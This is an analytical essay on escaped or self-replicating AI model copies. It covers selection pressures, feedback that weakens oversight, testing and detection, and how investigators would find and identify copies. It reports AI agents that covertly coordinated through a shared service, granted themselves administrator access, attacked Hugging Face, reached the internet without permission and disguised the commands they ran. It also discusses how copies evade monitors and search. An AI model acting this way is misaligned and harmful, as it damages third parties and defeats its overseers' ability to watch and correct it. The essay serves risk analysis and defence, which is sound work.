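| Harness | The holder or the agent adds tools or repairs faults | Yes, if the new copy uses the same harness |
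| Retrained weights | The holder or the agent trains the model further | Yes, exactly |

Selection can act on any of these parts that varies and passes to new copies. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) treats a modified model or agent as the equivalent of biological offspring. It calls evolution Lamarckian when later agents inherit what earlier ones learned. Such changes can accumulate faster than in biology because, as the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research in Hungary points out, they need not wait for useful random mutations.

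The Hugging Face incident contains a small example of working methods evolving, rather than a population of self-copying agents, and it required no change to the weights. On 9 July an agent set up a mailbox where others could leave replies, but nobody used it. About five hours later another agent, apparently unaware of the first attempt, had the same idea, and this time the practice spread. Agents that discovered the board after 13 July also copied earlier agents' practice of signing messages. The practices varied, agents copied them from one another, and some lasted longer than others.

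Among agents that do copy themselves, the strength of selection depends on their number. Suppose a population stays at *N* copies, and a new variant leaves 5 percent more successors per generation than the others, so that its advantage *s* is 0.05. A standard approximation from population genetics gives the chance that the descendants of a single copy of this variant eventually replace all the others:

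(1 − exp(−2*s*)) / (1 − exp(−2*Ns*))

In a population of 1,000 copies, a single variant with a small advantage has about a 9.5 percent chance of eventually replacing the others, compared with 0.1 percent for a variant with no advantage. With ten copies, the chances are closer, at about 15 percent and 10 percent. Hardware would probably limit an escaped frontier model to a few copies, so chance would matter more than small advantages. Selection is a more realistic concern for small open-weight models that can run on many cheap devices.

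Defenders can also unintentionally select for copies that are harder to find. Suppose 1 percent of copies are quieter than the rest, so searchers remove 20 percent of them a week instead of 40 percent, and all copies start new ones at the same rate. In the simple birth-death model, the ratio of quiet to ordinary copies then grows as exp(0.2*t*), with *t* in weeks. If the population lasts long enough, quiet copies will make up half of it after about 23 weeks, even if the total is shrinking. Searchers who rely on one telltale sign would find a smaller and smaller share of the remaining copies.

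### Domesticated or feral

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfish AI follows from this. They treat the conditions as a minimum and, following the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, regard evolution as more or less Darwinian along several dimensions. Evolution is less Darwinian when innovations pass between lineages, as when one company borrows another's ideas, and even less so when intelligent designers choose what to keep. In their view, AI development therefore resembles the breeding of domestic animals, in which people can select for docility. Competition also doesn't necessarily make products dangerous. Airlines compete for passengers who care about safety, and flying has become much safer.

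OpenAI's experience weakens the comparison with breeding. The company controlled its research model's training, yet that training rewarded unintended uses of infrastructure because they earned marks. Breeders get the traits their selection rewards, which may not be the ones they intended. But the incident does not fit Hendrycks's prediction of selfishness well either, since some agents gave up their own runs to help others. Evolution can produce altruism towards close relatives, and copies of one model are as closely related as possible, but these agents probably learned to cooperate from training in teamwork rather than from generations of competition to reproduce.

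The two sides largely agree about escaped copies. Boudry and Friederich write that AI systems would "go feral" if they copied themselves without human supervision. If the copies varied and competed for computing power and money, they could become dangerous in the way Hendrycks describes. Boudry repeats in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) that natural selection is proven to produce selfish and aggressive creatures, and that it works on computers too. Boudry and Friederich add that intelligent systems might plan their own evolution instead, but this would not necessarily help people, because the systems could choose their own goals.

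Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry make a similar distinction in a 2026 paper whose abstract appears in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*. In their "breeder" scenarios, people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, while in "ecosystem" scenarios, selection comes from an open environment. They want reproduction to stay under complete human control. Boudry replied that they had overstated how close the danger is. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), they answer that a lack of certainty does not justify delaying cost-effective precautions against serious or irreversible harm. This is a reasonable argument for such precautions, but it does not establish that the danger is close.

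By this distinction, an escape does not always create an ecosystem. A gang that decides which stolen copies to run and how to change them is still a breeder, though it selects for profit instead of safety. An ecosystem begins when copies persist because they happen to find resources and avoid removal, without anyone choosing them. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) propose assessing whether the system around a model can evolve, in addition to testing the model itself. That would suit escaped copies, whose instructions, memory and harness could change many times while the weights stay the same.

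Selection can also make a population less safe without any agent failing a test. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) calls this the "Simpson's paradox of safety", after a statistical puzzle in which a trend within groups disappears or reverses in the combined data. Suppose a safety test allows unsafe actions in up to 2 percent of tasks. Nine in ten agents act unsafely in 0.5 percent of tasks and the rest in 2 percent, for an average of 0.65 percent. If the less careful agents work faster and come to make up nine in ten, the average rises to 1.85 percent, although every agent still passes.

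The survey concludes that tests of isolated agents cannot detect such a change. That goes too far for this example, because regular tests of a random sample of agents in use would show the average rising. A test before release would miss the rise, since the mixture changes afterwards. Nobody could draw a random sample of escaped copies, because the copies investigators find are likely to be the least well hidden.

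### Feedback on oversight

EleutherAI's model of cooperative and uncooperative AI labour shows how feedback can weaken oversight. Its central variable, *q*, is the uncooperative share of the AI labour that builds the next AI systems. Each round of development moves *q* towards the uncooperative share of newly produced AI labour. That share depends on leakage, *k*, the fraction of cooperative work that accidentally produces uncooperative systems, and on how well uncooperative work reproduces itself compared with cooperative work. It also depends on *O*, the share of misbehaviour that people and cooperative AI have already found and fixed.

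A simplified version makes the mechanism easier to see. Ignore human labour, which becomes relatively small as AI labour grows, and let both kinds of AI work reproduce equally well. Hold *O* constant and assume that every fix turns uncooperative work into cooperative work. The uncooperative share then settles where

*q* = (1 − *O*) × (*k* × (1 − *q*) + *q*)

If *k* is 0.05 and *O* is 0.2, *q* settles at about 17 percent. Raising *O* to 0.4 lowers *q* to 7 percent. If nobody fixes anything, *q* eventually reaches 100 percent however small the leakage is, because uncooperative work reproduces itself.

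In the full model *O* also changes, which creates the feedback. Uncooperative labour develops ways of avoiding detection, so a higher *q* lowers *O*, which raises *q* further. The growth of automation also lowers *O*, because overseers have more to watch. In the central estimate, *q* settles at about 25 percent. EleutherAI finds that bringing it below 10 percent would take about three times as much monitoring, or fixing problems about six times as fast. Even extremely fast fixing could not bring it below about 8 percent, because people can only fix problems they have found.

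A rise in observed misbehaviour gives some warning. In EleutherAI's simulations, 35 percent of futures end well. That share is 60 percent if observed misbehaviour is no higher than today when AI labour catches up with human labour, and 29 percent if it is higher. But every good simulated future has a bad counterpart whose rate of observed misbehaviour stays within two percentage points of the good one's indefinitely, so a low rate cannot prove that oversight is working.

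The model leaves out much of what would matter after an escape. It uses only misbehaviour measured at frontier developers, not other sources such as cybercrime. It also holds policy fixed, so no company or government reacts as *q* rises. The part most relevant to escaped copies is the rate at which uncooperative behaviour reproduces itself. Hendrycks expects uncooperative systems to spread better than cooperative ones, but EleutherAI gives neither an advantage in its central estimate. This rate can decide the outcome, because if uncooperative systems spread about 30 percent less well, their share would stay just below 10 percent. EleutherAI doubts that a single experiment could settle the disagreement, because the rate depends on the real environment and on the best strategy that any uncooperative system discovers.

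*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people's work and participation. As AI takes over that work, people lose some of their influence, even if every AI system does what its operator wants. For instance, a government that gets most of its money from AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens than one that depends on taxing their wages. A loss of influence in one area can also cause losses in others. Companies that need fewer workers can use their profits to lobby for rules that favour more automation, which further weakens workers.

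People could interrupt this process while they still have influence, for example by changing who owns AI companies or how governments tax them. Kulveit and colleagues answer that competition puts any one company or country that holds back at a disadvantage. Their argument is a forecast, not an observed result, but it explains how a system could cause harm even if all its parts pass their tests. The argument does not depend on a model escaping. If it is right, people should already be working on these institutions, and finding one escaped copy would do little to change the reasons for that work.

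### Testing groups before release

A sceptic could answer that developers can test groups of agents as well as single ones. The Hugging Face incident supports this point, because it happened during a developer's own tests. Earlier, on 27 June, an alert had led OpenAI's staff to agents using the shared service as a message board, but the on-call team advised that the test did not need to stop. OpenAI had evidence of group behaviour and failed to recognise its importance. It now plans training and tests for interactions between agents.

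Developers can also learn from changing an agent's surroundings. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often models attacked infrastructure outside their task. In preliminary experiments, the rate fell by more than a factor of 100 when a model ran with the harness and instructions that OpenAI uses for ChatGPT. The result supports the claim that deployment conditions matter greatly, but it came from an ordinary developer test. The rate without the harness and instructions would be a safer guide to an escaped copy's behavior, since whoever held the copy could leave them out.

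Group tests are harder to design than tests of one agent. A trial with 16 agents may reveal little about 1,200 if agents begin to coordinate well only when their number passes some threshold. Mixed groups add many more cases. Ten kinds of agent can form 45 pairs and 120 trios, even before testers vary the number of each kind. An escaped copy might also meet agents built after the tests. A realistic test needs capable agents, working tools and something worth attacking, so the test itself can cause the harm it is meant to predict.

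Coordination is the easiest mechanism to test because it can appear within hours. Researchers could study selection by letting agents copy and modify themselves on a closed network for many generations, but the result would depend on the resources and dangers the researchers put there. No laboratory can reproduce years of decisions by governments, companies and voters. So single-model tests do miss harmful interactions, but this does not make testing models less important. Developers can find some of those interactions before release by testing more agents together, and the results would help them decide which models need stronger safeguards against escape.

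## The case that capability still decides

The argument's fifth premise is that, after an escape, money spent on the models' surroundings (compute providers, payments, vulnerable software and the removal of copies) prevents more harm than money spent on measuring or limiting new models. Testing groups of agents before release is still capability work, so the premise gives it lower priority. Critics can accept that nobody could recall an escaped copy and still reject this premise, because what the copy can do determines how much damage it causes and how soon newer models surpass it.

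### The size of the harm

Expected harm is the number of escaped copies, *N*, times the average harm each one does, *h*. A model's capability mainly affects *h*, and in 2026 *h* changed faster than any search for copies could change *N*.

The best evidence comes from Zero Energy, a simulated company network on which AISI tests whether models can carry out a whole attack. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), it has stronger security controls than the small, weakly defended network that Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat in April, and its builders planted no route in. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that AISI spent five months on it with the security firm SpecterOps and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every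 attempt. GPT-6 Astra solved the network in all 11 runs that finished, at a median cost of $429, and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12, at a median of 15.4 hours and $168.

AISI said the results support OpenAI's rating of both Astra models as "Critical" in cybersecurity. OpenAI applies that rating to a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a broad goal.

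Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) stresses that the models ran with their safeguards off, that no security team was watching, and that a setup error gave them a head start. The missing safeguards matter for judging the public version but much less for judging an escaped copy, which could run without them. The missing security team is a more serious limit. A median of 15.4 hours is only about a sixteenth of the ten days companies typically take to detect an intrusion, but some organisations are much faster. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which covers other targets, found that the model could consistently exploit serious flaws but did not succeed against fully hardened systems.

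Even with these limits, the result counts against the fifth premise. Going by AISI's runs, one copy of GPT-6 Astra would have got through Zero Energy, while ten copies of GPT-5.6 Sol would not. Capability also affects *N*, because stronger models replicated much more often in Palisade's tests.

The best reply is that *h* depends on the target as well as the model. AISI staff spent two weeks using frontier models to search a staging version of their own research platform for configuration errors. They found and fixed several, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. Such repairs protect against every copy of every model, including future ones, while limiting a new model protects only against that model. But thousands of organisations have to make their own repairs, whereas a single developer can protect all of them from a model by withholding it. If a network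 built to good practice can be breached for $168, routine repairs will not be enough against the strongest copies.

### A copy that could improve itself

A copy able to improve itself would make *h* grow over time, so it might eventually do more damage than a large population of fixed copies. AI already speeds up AI research inside the companies that build it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic is now making progress about twice as fast as it did before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders can't easily check this estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, as METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

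In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning AI that a company would rather have than a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also think China could probably steal the recipe for training such a system, and maybe its weights. The forecast is volatile. Less than three months earlier, the most bullish of them gave even odds that such a system would arrive before 2029.

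All this progress happened at companies with enormous computing power, which an escaped copy would lack. Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who says AI companies use their models with something like 10,000 times more computing power than outsiders do. If the pace of research were proportional to computing power, a copy with a ten-thousandth of its developer's computing power would need 27 years to match one day of the developer's research. The dependence is probably weaker, but even if the pace rose only with the fourth root of computing power, the copy would work at a tenth of the developer's speed.

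A self-improving copy would therefore probably lose ground to its developer unless it obtained far more hardware or the developer stopped work. If a government ordered a long pause in AI development after an escape, even a slowly improving copy could catch up, so the government would be relying on searchers having found every copy.

Before a model escapes, its developers can test whether it can do its own research. After an escape, defenders can restrict the copy's hardware but can't remove that ability. The possibility of an escaped model doing its own research is the strongest reason to keep capability work at the centre of AI safety. Forecasters expect such a model in 2027, but no one has shown that one exists.

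### How fast a frozen copy falls behind

An escaped copy that doesn't improve itself keeps the same weights while developers release better models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, METR, 2026) estimates that time horizons double about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. At that rate, the newest models' horizon after *t* months is 2^(*t*/3.6) times that of a model frozen at the start. Public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours, which gives the following figures if the trend continues.

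| Months after the escape | Frozen copy | Newest models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27 hours | 27 hours | 1 |
| 3.6 | 27 hours | 54 hours | 2 |
| 6 | 27 hours | 86 hours | 3.2 |
| 12 | 27 hours | 272 hours | 10 |

A year after the escape, the newest models would handle tasks that take a person nearly seven working weeks, while the escaped copy would still be limited to tasks that take little more than three days. On this view, the copy soon becomes a minor problem and the safety of the newest models matters most.

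Time horizons measure a narrow range of work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and that a computer can score the answers automatically. The human times come from skilled professionals who start each task without background knowledge, like a new employee. A horizon of 27 hours does not mean that an agent can run unattended for 27 hours or do everything a person does in that time.

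Progress may be slower outside programming and mathematics. Epoch AI found the recent acceleration concentrated in those two fields, where correct answers are easy to check. METR's November update included some tasks that call for judgement, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the tests designed by AI models useful. An escaped copy would also have to hide, persuade people and choose whom to trust. If models improve more slowly at these skills, the copy will stay competitive in them for longer than the table suggests.

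A tenfold gap in task length also produces a smaller gap in success rates. METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that relates a model's chance of success to the length of the task. If a model succeeds 80 percent of the time on tasks a fifth as long as its horizon, the curve gives it about a 12 percent chance on tasks ten times as long as its horizon. A year-old copy would therefore still complete about one in eight of the tasks that the newest models complete half the time. Trying again would not always help. On tasks close to its horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and varied only on the rest, so a copy that failed against one target would often do better to move on to the next.

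The main weakness of the ageing argument is that a weak target does not become stronger when a developer releases a new model. A copy has to outdo other models to sell its work, but it only has to beat a computer's defences to break in. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 percent of organisations are as weakly defended as AISI's April network, and that a fifth of those improve their defences each year. After a year, 32 percent are still weak. The copy's horizon is now a tenth of the frontier's, but the number of organisations it can break into has fallen by only a fifth. Ageing protects organisations that update their defences and does little for the others, which need the kind of help that the fifth premise favours.

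### Models anyone can download

If similar models are already free to download, one escape may change little. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long ago a publicly available closed model first matched the scores of the best open-weight models. On 3 December 2026, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind on a general index of ability, and Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro beat GPT-6 Astra on a related index.

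General scores understate the gap in hacking, the ability that matters most for an escaped copy. Kimi K3, the predecessor of Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 95 days behind at its release in July by Raschka's measure. But *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reported that it scored 32.2 percent on cyberattack ability in a joint British and American study, against an average of 76.2 percent for leading American models. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) ranked Z.ai's GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) also put the gap at six to seven months in late October, before Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

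AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) suggests that the cyber gap is still broadly in line with AISI's July estimate of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Mythos 5, a model from June, on three new simulated networks. Neither model completed AISI's hardest one.

An escape would therefore put a given level of hacking ability into circulation a few months earlier than open-weight releases would. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in mid-November, so if the gap stays at 4 to 7 months, an open-weight model of similar hacking ability should appear between March and June 2027. The gap would be larger if the developer had never released the escaped model, since these comparisons cover only public models.

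Being "already in circulation" also means less for the largest models than for small ones, because few of the many people who can download a very large model can run it. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion weights, which take up 1,500 gigabytes even at half a byte each. Running it would take 19 H100 chips, which rent for about $35,000 to $55,000 a month in total.

Another answer to the objection is that a copy pursuing its own aims differs from a tool that people choose to run. Someone who uses an open-weight model for crime can be deterred by the threat of prison, run out of money, or decide to stop. Police can identify who benefits and trace the payments. A copy that had escaped by itself would have no operator to deter or arrest, and it might pursue aims that no criminal has.

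The difference is real, but it depends less on escape than it first appears. It does not apply to a stolen copy that a gang runs for profit, and it can arise without an escape, because anyone can tell an open-weight model to spread and then stop supervising it. In an essay in Foreign Policy, Schneier compares modern models to genies, which grant wishes in ways the wisher did not want, and argues that this will always be possible because people never specify their goals completely. If so, some tools that people choose to run will also pursue aims that nobody chose. A copy that escaped on its own would add to a problem that already exists with open-weight models.

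### Whether anything shifts

Critics can argue that an escape would change only what people pay attention to, because incentives and deployment conditions already mattered. Spammers, blackmailers and the people who passed LLaMA around responded to incentives long before anyone had to plan for an escaped frontier model. Schneier points out that the harness determines what a model does and how it does it, and this is equally true inside and outside a developer's data centre.

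The history is correct, but the conclusion does not follow. How best to divide a budget depends on how much harm each kind of work can still prevent, and an escape can change that. Let *C* be the harm expected from copies that are already out of reach, and *F* the harm expected from future models, if nobody does any further work on either. Suppose that capability work reduces only *F*, and would cut it by 86 percent if it received the whole budget. Work on the surroundings reduces both, but less effectively, by 63 percent for the whole budget. If a share *x* goes to capability work and both kinds of work have diminishing returns, the remaining harm is

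(*C* + *F* × exp(−2*x*)) × exp(−(1 − *x*))

This is smallest when exp(−2*x*) equals *C*/*F*, as long as that gives a share between 0 and 1.

| Harm from copies already out, as a share of harm from future models | Best share of the budget for the surroundings |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0% |
| 20% | 20% |
| 37% | 50% |
| 50% | 65% |
| 100% | 100% |

With these invented numbers, a small escape changes nothing, and a larger one supports the weak version of the claim. The strong version holds only if the escaped copies threaten more than about 37 percent as much harm as all future models together. So the shift can be real even though incentives always mattered. It can also reverse if new models become more dangerous while the escaped ones stay the same, because *C*/*F* then falls and money should move back to capability work.

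The result depends heavily on the assumption that capability work is better than work on the surroundings at reducing harm from future models. If the two were equally good at that, the whole budget should go to work on the surroundings after even a trivial escape, because it also reduces harm from copies. Nobody has measured how much either kind of work reduces harm from future models. AISI's result on Zero Energy favours the assumption, since it suggests that good ordinary defences do not stop the newest models.

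### AI systems as a check on other AI systems

Defenders have models too, and people disagree about whether friendly AI systems could restrain hostile ones. Schneier wants the best available AI on the defending side. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano states the hopeful view more generally in his "strategy-stealing assumption", which is that people with equally capable systems can do whatever a hostile system can do to gain influence. The side with more resources should then win, so an escaped copy on a few rented chips would have poor prospects against defenders with whole data centres.

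However, attack and defence are not symmetrical, because an attacker needs only one way in. Suppose that a network has 20 weaknesses. The defender's model has a 90 percent chance of finding and closing each one, and the attacker's model has a 50 percent chance of finding each one left open. The attacker still has a 64 percent chance of finding at least one way in (1 − 0.95²⁰), even though the defender's model is more reliable. If the defender's chance of closing each weakness rises to 99 percent, the attacker's chance falls to about 10 percent. Superior AI therefore protects a network only if it is far better than the attacker's and the defenders have access to it, and Hugging Face did not have that access in July.

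A hostile copy also has more freedom than defenders' systems, which have to obey the law, avoid damaging the networks they protect and often wait for a person's approval. Defenders could remove these limits to let their systems act at full speed, but they would then depend on systems that nobody was closely supervising.

The hopeful view also assumes that the AI systems used for defense are friendly. None of the agents in the Hugging Face attack alerted a human, and Lifland and colleagues think companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher. A defender might run the same model that had escaped, with the same hidden inclinations. Defenders would have to test AI systems thoroughly before relying on them to police others, and that testing is capability work. This counts against the strong version, because using AI to protect the surroundings makes it more important to know what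 each model can and will do.

### Six cases

How much of the claim holds depends on the number of escaped copies and on how capable they are compared with the models their targets use. In the grid below, "few" means one good search could plausibly remove every copy, and "many" means a population that replaces the copies it loses.

| Copy compared with the defenders' models | Few copies | Many copies |
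|---|---|---|
| Weaker | **Neither version.** Ordinary security can cope, and open-weight models already pose a similar threat. | **Weak version.** Somebody has to repair and clean up vulnerable machines, but new models remain the greater danger. |
| Equal | **Weak version.** A quick search may remove every copy, and preventing a second escape matters as much. | **Strong version, while the match lasts.** Limits on new models do nothing about copies that are already as good. |
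| Stronger | **Weak version.** The search is urgent, but so is finding out what the model can do. | **Strong version, if anything works.** Defenders have to change the surroundings faster than the copies adapt. |

The same escape can belong in different cells for different victims. A copy of GPT-6.2 Astra might match the models protecting a large bank but be far stronger than anything a small hospital uses. The verdicts assume that the copies cannot improve themselves. If they could, a few strong copies might become as urgent as many.

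The strong version holds only if there are many copies, and in December 2026 a few copies are more likely because of the hardware a frontier model needs. The number could grow later, but the copies would become outdated in the meantime. At the invented rates used earlier, 0.5 a week for acquisition and 0.4 for removal, the expected number of copies takes about 46 weeks to rise from 1 to 100. By then, the newest models would be able to handle tasks about eight times as long as the copies could. Defenders who kept up to date would face many weak copies, which supports only the weak version. A small model that doubled every three days would go from 1 copy to 100 in about 20 days, too soon to become noticeably outdated, but it would start out weaker than the defenders' models. For the strong version to hold, a model would have to be as capable as a frontier model and spread as fast as a small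 one.

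## What finding one copy would show, and how to look for others

How much of the claim holds depends on whether a few copies have escaped or many, and investigators who had just found their first copy would not know. They would have to estimate how many other copies there are from how good their search was and what they believed before it.

### How many others to expect

Imagine that investigators have a 10 percent chance of finding each copy, independently of the others, and have found exactly one. If *N* copies exist, the probability of that result is

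0.1 × *N* × 0.9^(*N* − 1)

This comes to 10 percent for one copy, 39 percent for ten and 3 percent for fifty. Investigators who initially thought every total from one upwards was equally likely can use these probabilities as weights. The weighted average total is 19, so they should expect 18 more copies. There is a 1 percent chance that they have found the only copy, and about a 5 percent chance that more than 44 others remain.

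A different starting belief gives a very different answer. The Poisson distribution describes how often something happens when the occurrences are independent and their average rate is fixed. If the number of copies follows this distribution with a known mean of 1, investigators should expect only 0.9 undiscovered copies, whether they have found one copy or none.

The discovery makes no difference in the Poisson case because the investigators already know how often copies arise. Similarly, people in a town that they know averages one house fire a year learn nothing about the other houses from one fire. With equal weights on every total, the investigators start without knowing whether there are three copies or three thousand, so they learn something about the total from each discovery. They also treat very large totals as being as likely as small ones, which may not be justified given the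 shortage of hardware. If they were sure that no more than ten copies could be running, the same calculation would give about 5 others instead of 18.

Real investigators would have only a rough idea of the mean. They might think there is a 90 percent chance that escapes are rare, with a mean of 0.1 copies, and a 10 percent chance that they are common, with a mean of 9.1. The overall mean is still 1. But finding one copy raises the probability that escapes are common from 10 to 80 percent, which also raises the expected number of undiscovered copies.

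| Belief before the search | Undiscovered copies to expect after finding none | After finding one |
|---|---|---|
| Every total from one upwards is equally likely | 10 | 18 |
| Poisson with a known mean of 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Poisson with a mean of either 0.1 (90% likely) or 9.1 (10% likely) | 0.4 | 6.6 |

The last row is closest to the situation in December 2026, when nobody knew how often frontier models might escape. A first confirmed copy would be good evidence that barriers were weaker than developers had thought, and other copies might have escaped the same way.

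The answer also depends on how likely the search was to find each copy, which nobody has measured. If every total number of copies was equally likely before the search, investigators who found one copy should expect 2 others if they had a 50 percent chance of finding each copy, and 198 others if they had a 1 percent chance. This calculation treats copies as unrelated, although one copy can start others. At the invented rates used earlier, a line of copies that has survived for ten weeks contains nearly ten on average, so investigators would need to find out how long the copy they found had been running.

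### Which model it is

The most reliable way to identify a copy is to compare its weights with the developer's. The developer can do this if police seize the server. An exact copy matches number for number, and a retrained one usually still resembles the original. But as *EverTracer* (2025) points out, methods that compare weights or a model's internal activity need full access to the model. Investigators who can only exchange messages with a suspicious system have to work from its answers.

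Those answers can be very short. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) asked models in four languages for trivial one-word answers, such as a random number between 1 and 100. Each model favors certain answers, so the distribution of its answers serves as a fingerprint. Asking the system which model it is would be much less useful, because models sometimes give the wrong name.

A matching fingerprint is good evidence of which model produced the answers, but not of where it ran. The agent might be using the developer's servers through a stolen account. Investigators could send the system an unusual question and ask the developer to look for it in its logs. If the question is there, the developer can block the account. If it isn't, and the answers still match, a copy of the weights is probably running elsewhere. A fingerprint can also mislead, because a service may imitate another model's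 fingerprint, as *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"* (2026) warns.

Collins (2026) reported in *Irregular AI lab spots agents switching models without humans instruction* that an agent had changed its own underlying model. Investigators who have identified an agent's model once may therefore have to test the agent again later, even if its memory and tools are unchanged.

The Hugging Face attack shows how investigators can identify an attacker without a fingerprint. The company knew that an AI agent had broken in, but Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that it did not know which model was responsible. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored in an outside account. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, the company replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the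 attack, and that its own investigation had found the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server. The sequence of events in OpenAI's technical report indicates that neither company could have made this match alone.

### Whether it is uncontrolled, and how it left

A running copy of a frontier model may be legitimate, because developers run models in several companies' data centres and give outside testers access to them. Investigators therefore have to ask the developer for a list of authorised copies and the compute provider for the customer's name, and then find out whether anyone accountable can observe, correct and stop the system.

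The developer's list may be wrong. By 23 July, OpenAI's staff had reported shutting down everything that ran on the family of models behind the attack. On 29 July they found another checkpoint (a version saved during training) still in light use and shut it down. It had not escaped, but if an outsider had come across its answers on 27 July, the company's records would have wrongly suggested that they came from an uncontrolled copy.

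Finding out how a copy left is harder still. The developer's records may identify the account that read the weight files, but the account's owner may not have been responsible. In July, OpenAI's agents worked largely with other people's credentials. An employee's login could therefore mean theft by that employee, theft by an intruder or self-exfiltration by an agent. Self-exfiltration would be much better supported by a full transcript in which an agent plans the transfer without being told to, then carries it out at the time the data left. If a person had told the agent to do it, the event would be a theft with AI as the tool.

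Investigators would also have to establish that no human or AI had altered the transcript. In more than 7 percent of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined, an agent ran one command while making it look as if it had run another. All the examples they saw were small, easily noticed tests, and they saw no successful change to the original records. That is reassuring about July, but agents trying to hide something from people might be more thorough than agents experimenting with fooling an automatic marker.

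A copy's later behaviour is weak evidence of whether it was stolen or escaped by itself. A gang can instruct a stolen copy to spread, and a copy that escaped by itself can end up working for a gang. But it is urgent to find out which happened, because the developer may still be running the same weights. If the copy escaped by itself, every other instance of the model might try to do the same.

### False alarms

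When real cases are rare, even an accurate test produces mostly false alarms. Suppose compute providers screen a million rented servers, ten of which run escaped copies. A test that catches 90 percent of copies and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of other servers would give 9 correct alarms and about 1,000 false ones. Running a second test of the same quality on the flagged servers would leave about 8 correct alarms and 1 false one, but only if the two tests' errors had different causes.

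Many services do not run the model they advertise. Bruckner cites audits in which a substantial share of commercial services deviated from the official weights. Bruckner also found a company's own-brand flagship indistinguishable from an open-weight Qwen model. When a fingerprint does not match the advertised model, a dishonest or careless seller is therefore a much more likely cause than an escape. A model trained on another model's output may also resemble that model.

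Authorised tests can also look like escapes. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that AISI deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for the July test in which it misbehaved. A programmer who dealt with that agent on GitHub could reasonably have taken it for an escaped copy, though AISI could stop it and soon did.

### How slowly incidents came to light in 2026

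Developers took weeks or months to understand several of the year's incidents, even though the agents ran on systems the developers controlled or rented.

| Activity | Start | When the developer understood it | What brought it to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents' message board | 12 May | 19–20 July | A security alert, after earlier warnings |
| Attack on Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July | The same alert, then contact with the victim |
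| Claude's intrusions into three organisations | April | 24 July | A review after OpenAI's disclosure |
| OpenAI agents on the German wiki | 24 May | Date not disclosed | Outside researchers, in late August |

An agent left a first file in the shared software service on 20 April, and the first message to other agents followed on 12 May. About two weeks later, one team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and others reaching the internet without permission, but the leaders responsible for detecting incidents did not learn how important this was. The Washington Post's *AI models are breaking out of their cages. Their creators are scrambling* (2026) is therefore only partly right in reporting that OpenAI staff had not noticed the agents' collusion for weeks.

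The alert of 27 June did not lead the on-call team to stop the test. Another chance came on 5 July, when staff investigating a failure of the shared service discovered that agents had given themselves administrator access to it. OpenAI removed that access and restarted its cybersecurity tests two days later. So its main failure was in how it passed on and interpreted warnings, and more sensors alone would not have corrected that.

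Even after Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, OpenAI did not suspect its own agents. The next day, it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, concludes that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate. OpenAI says that the system it now uses to monitor models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. However, OpenAI had used hindsight to improve that system's ability to spot this kind of behaviour, so the result is a poor guide to how well it would detect new kinds.

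Anthropic's delay had a simpler cause. Evidence of the April intrusion had been in its transcripts for about three months, but nobody had looked for it. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the company began reviewing its 141,006 test runs on 23 July, stopped all cybersecurity tests the same day and had identified all three incidents by the next day. McKerchar, in *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, an article for the security company Sophos, praises Anthropic for auditing itself but thinks it could have been faster.

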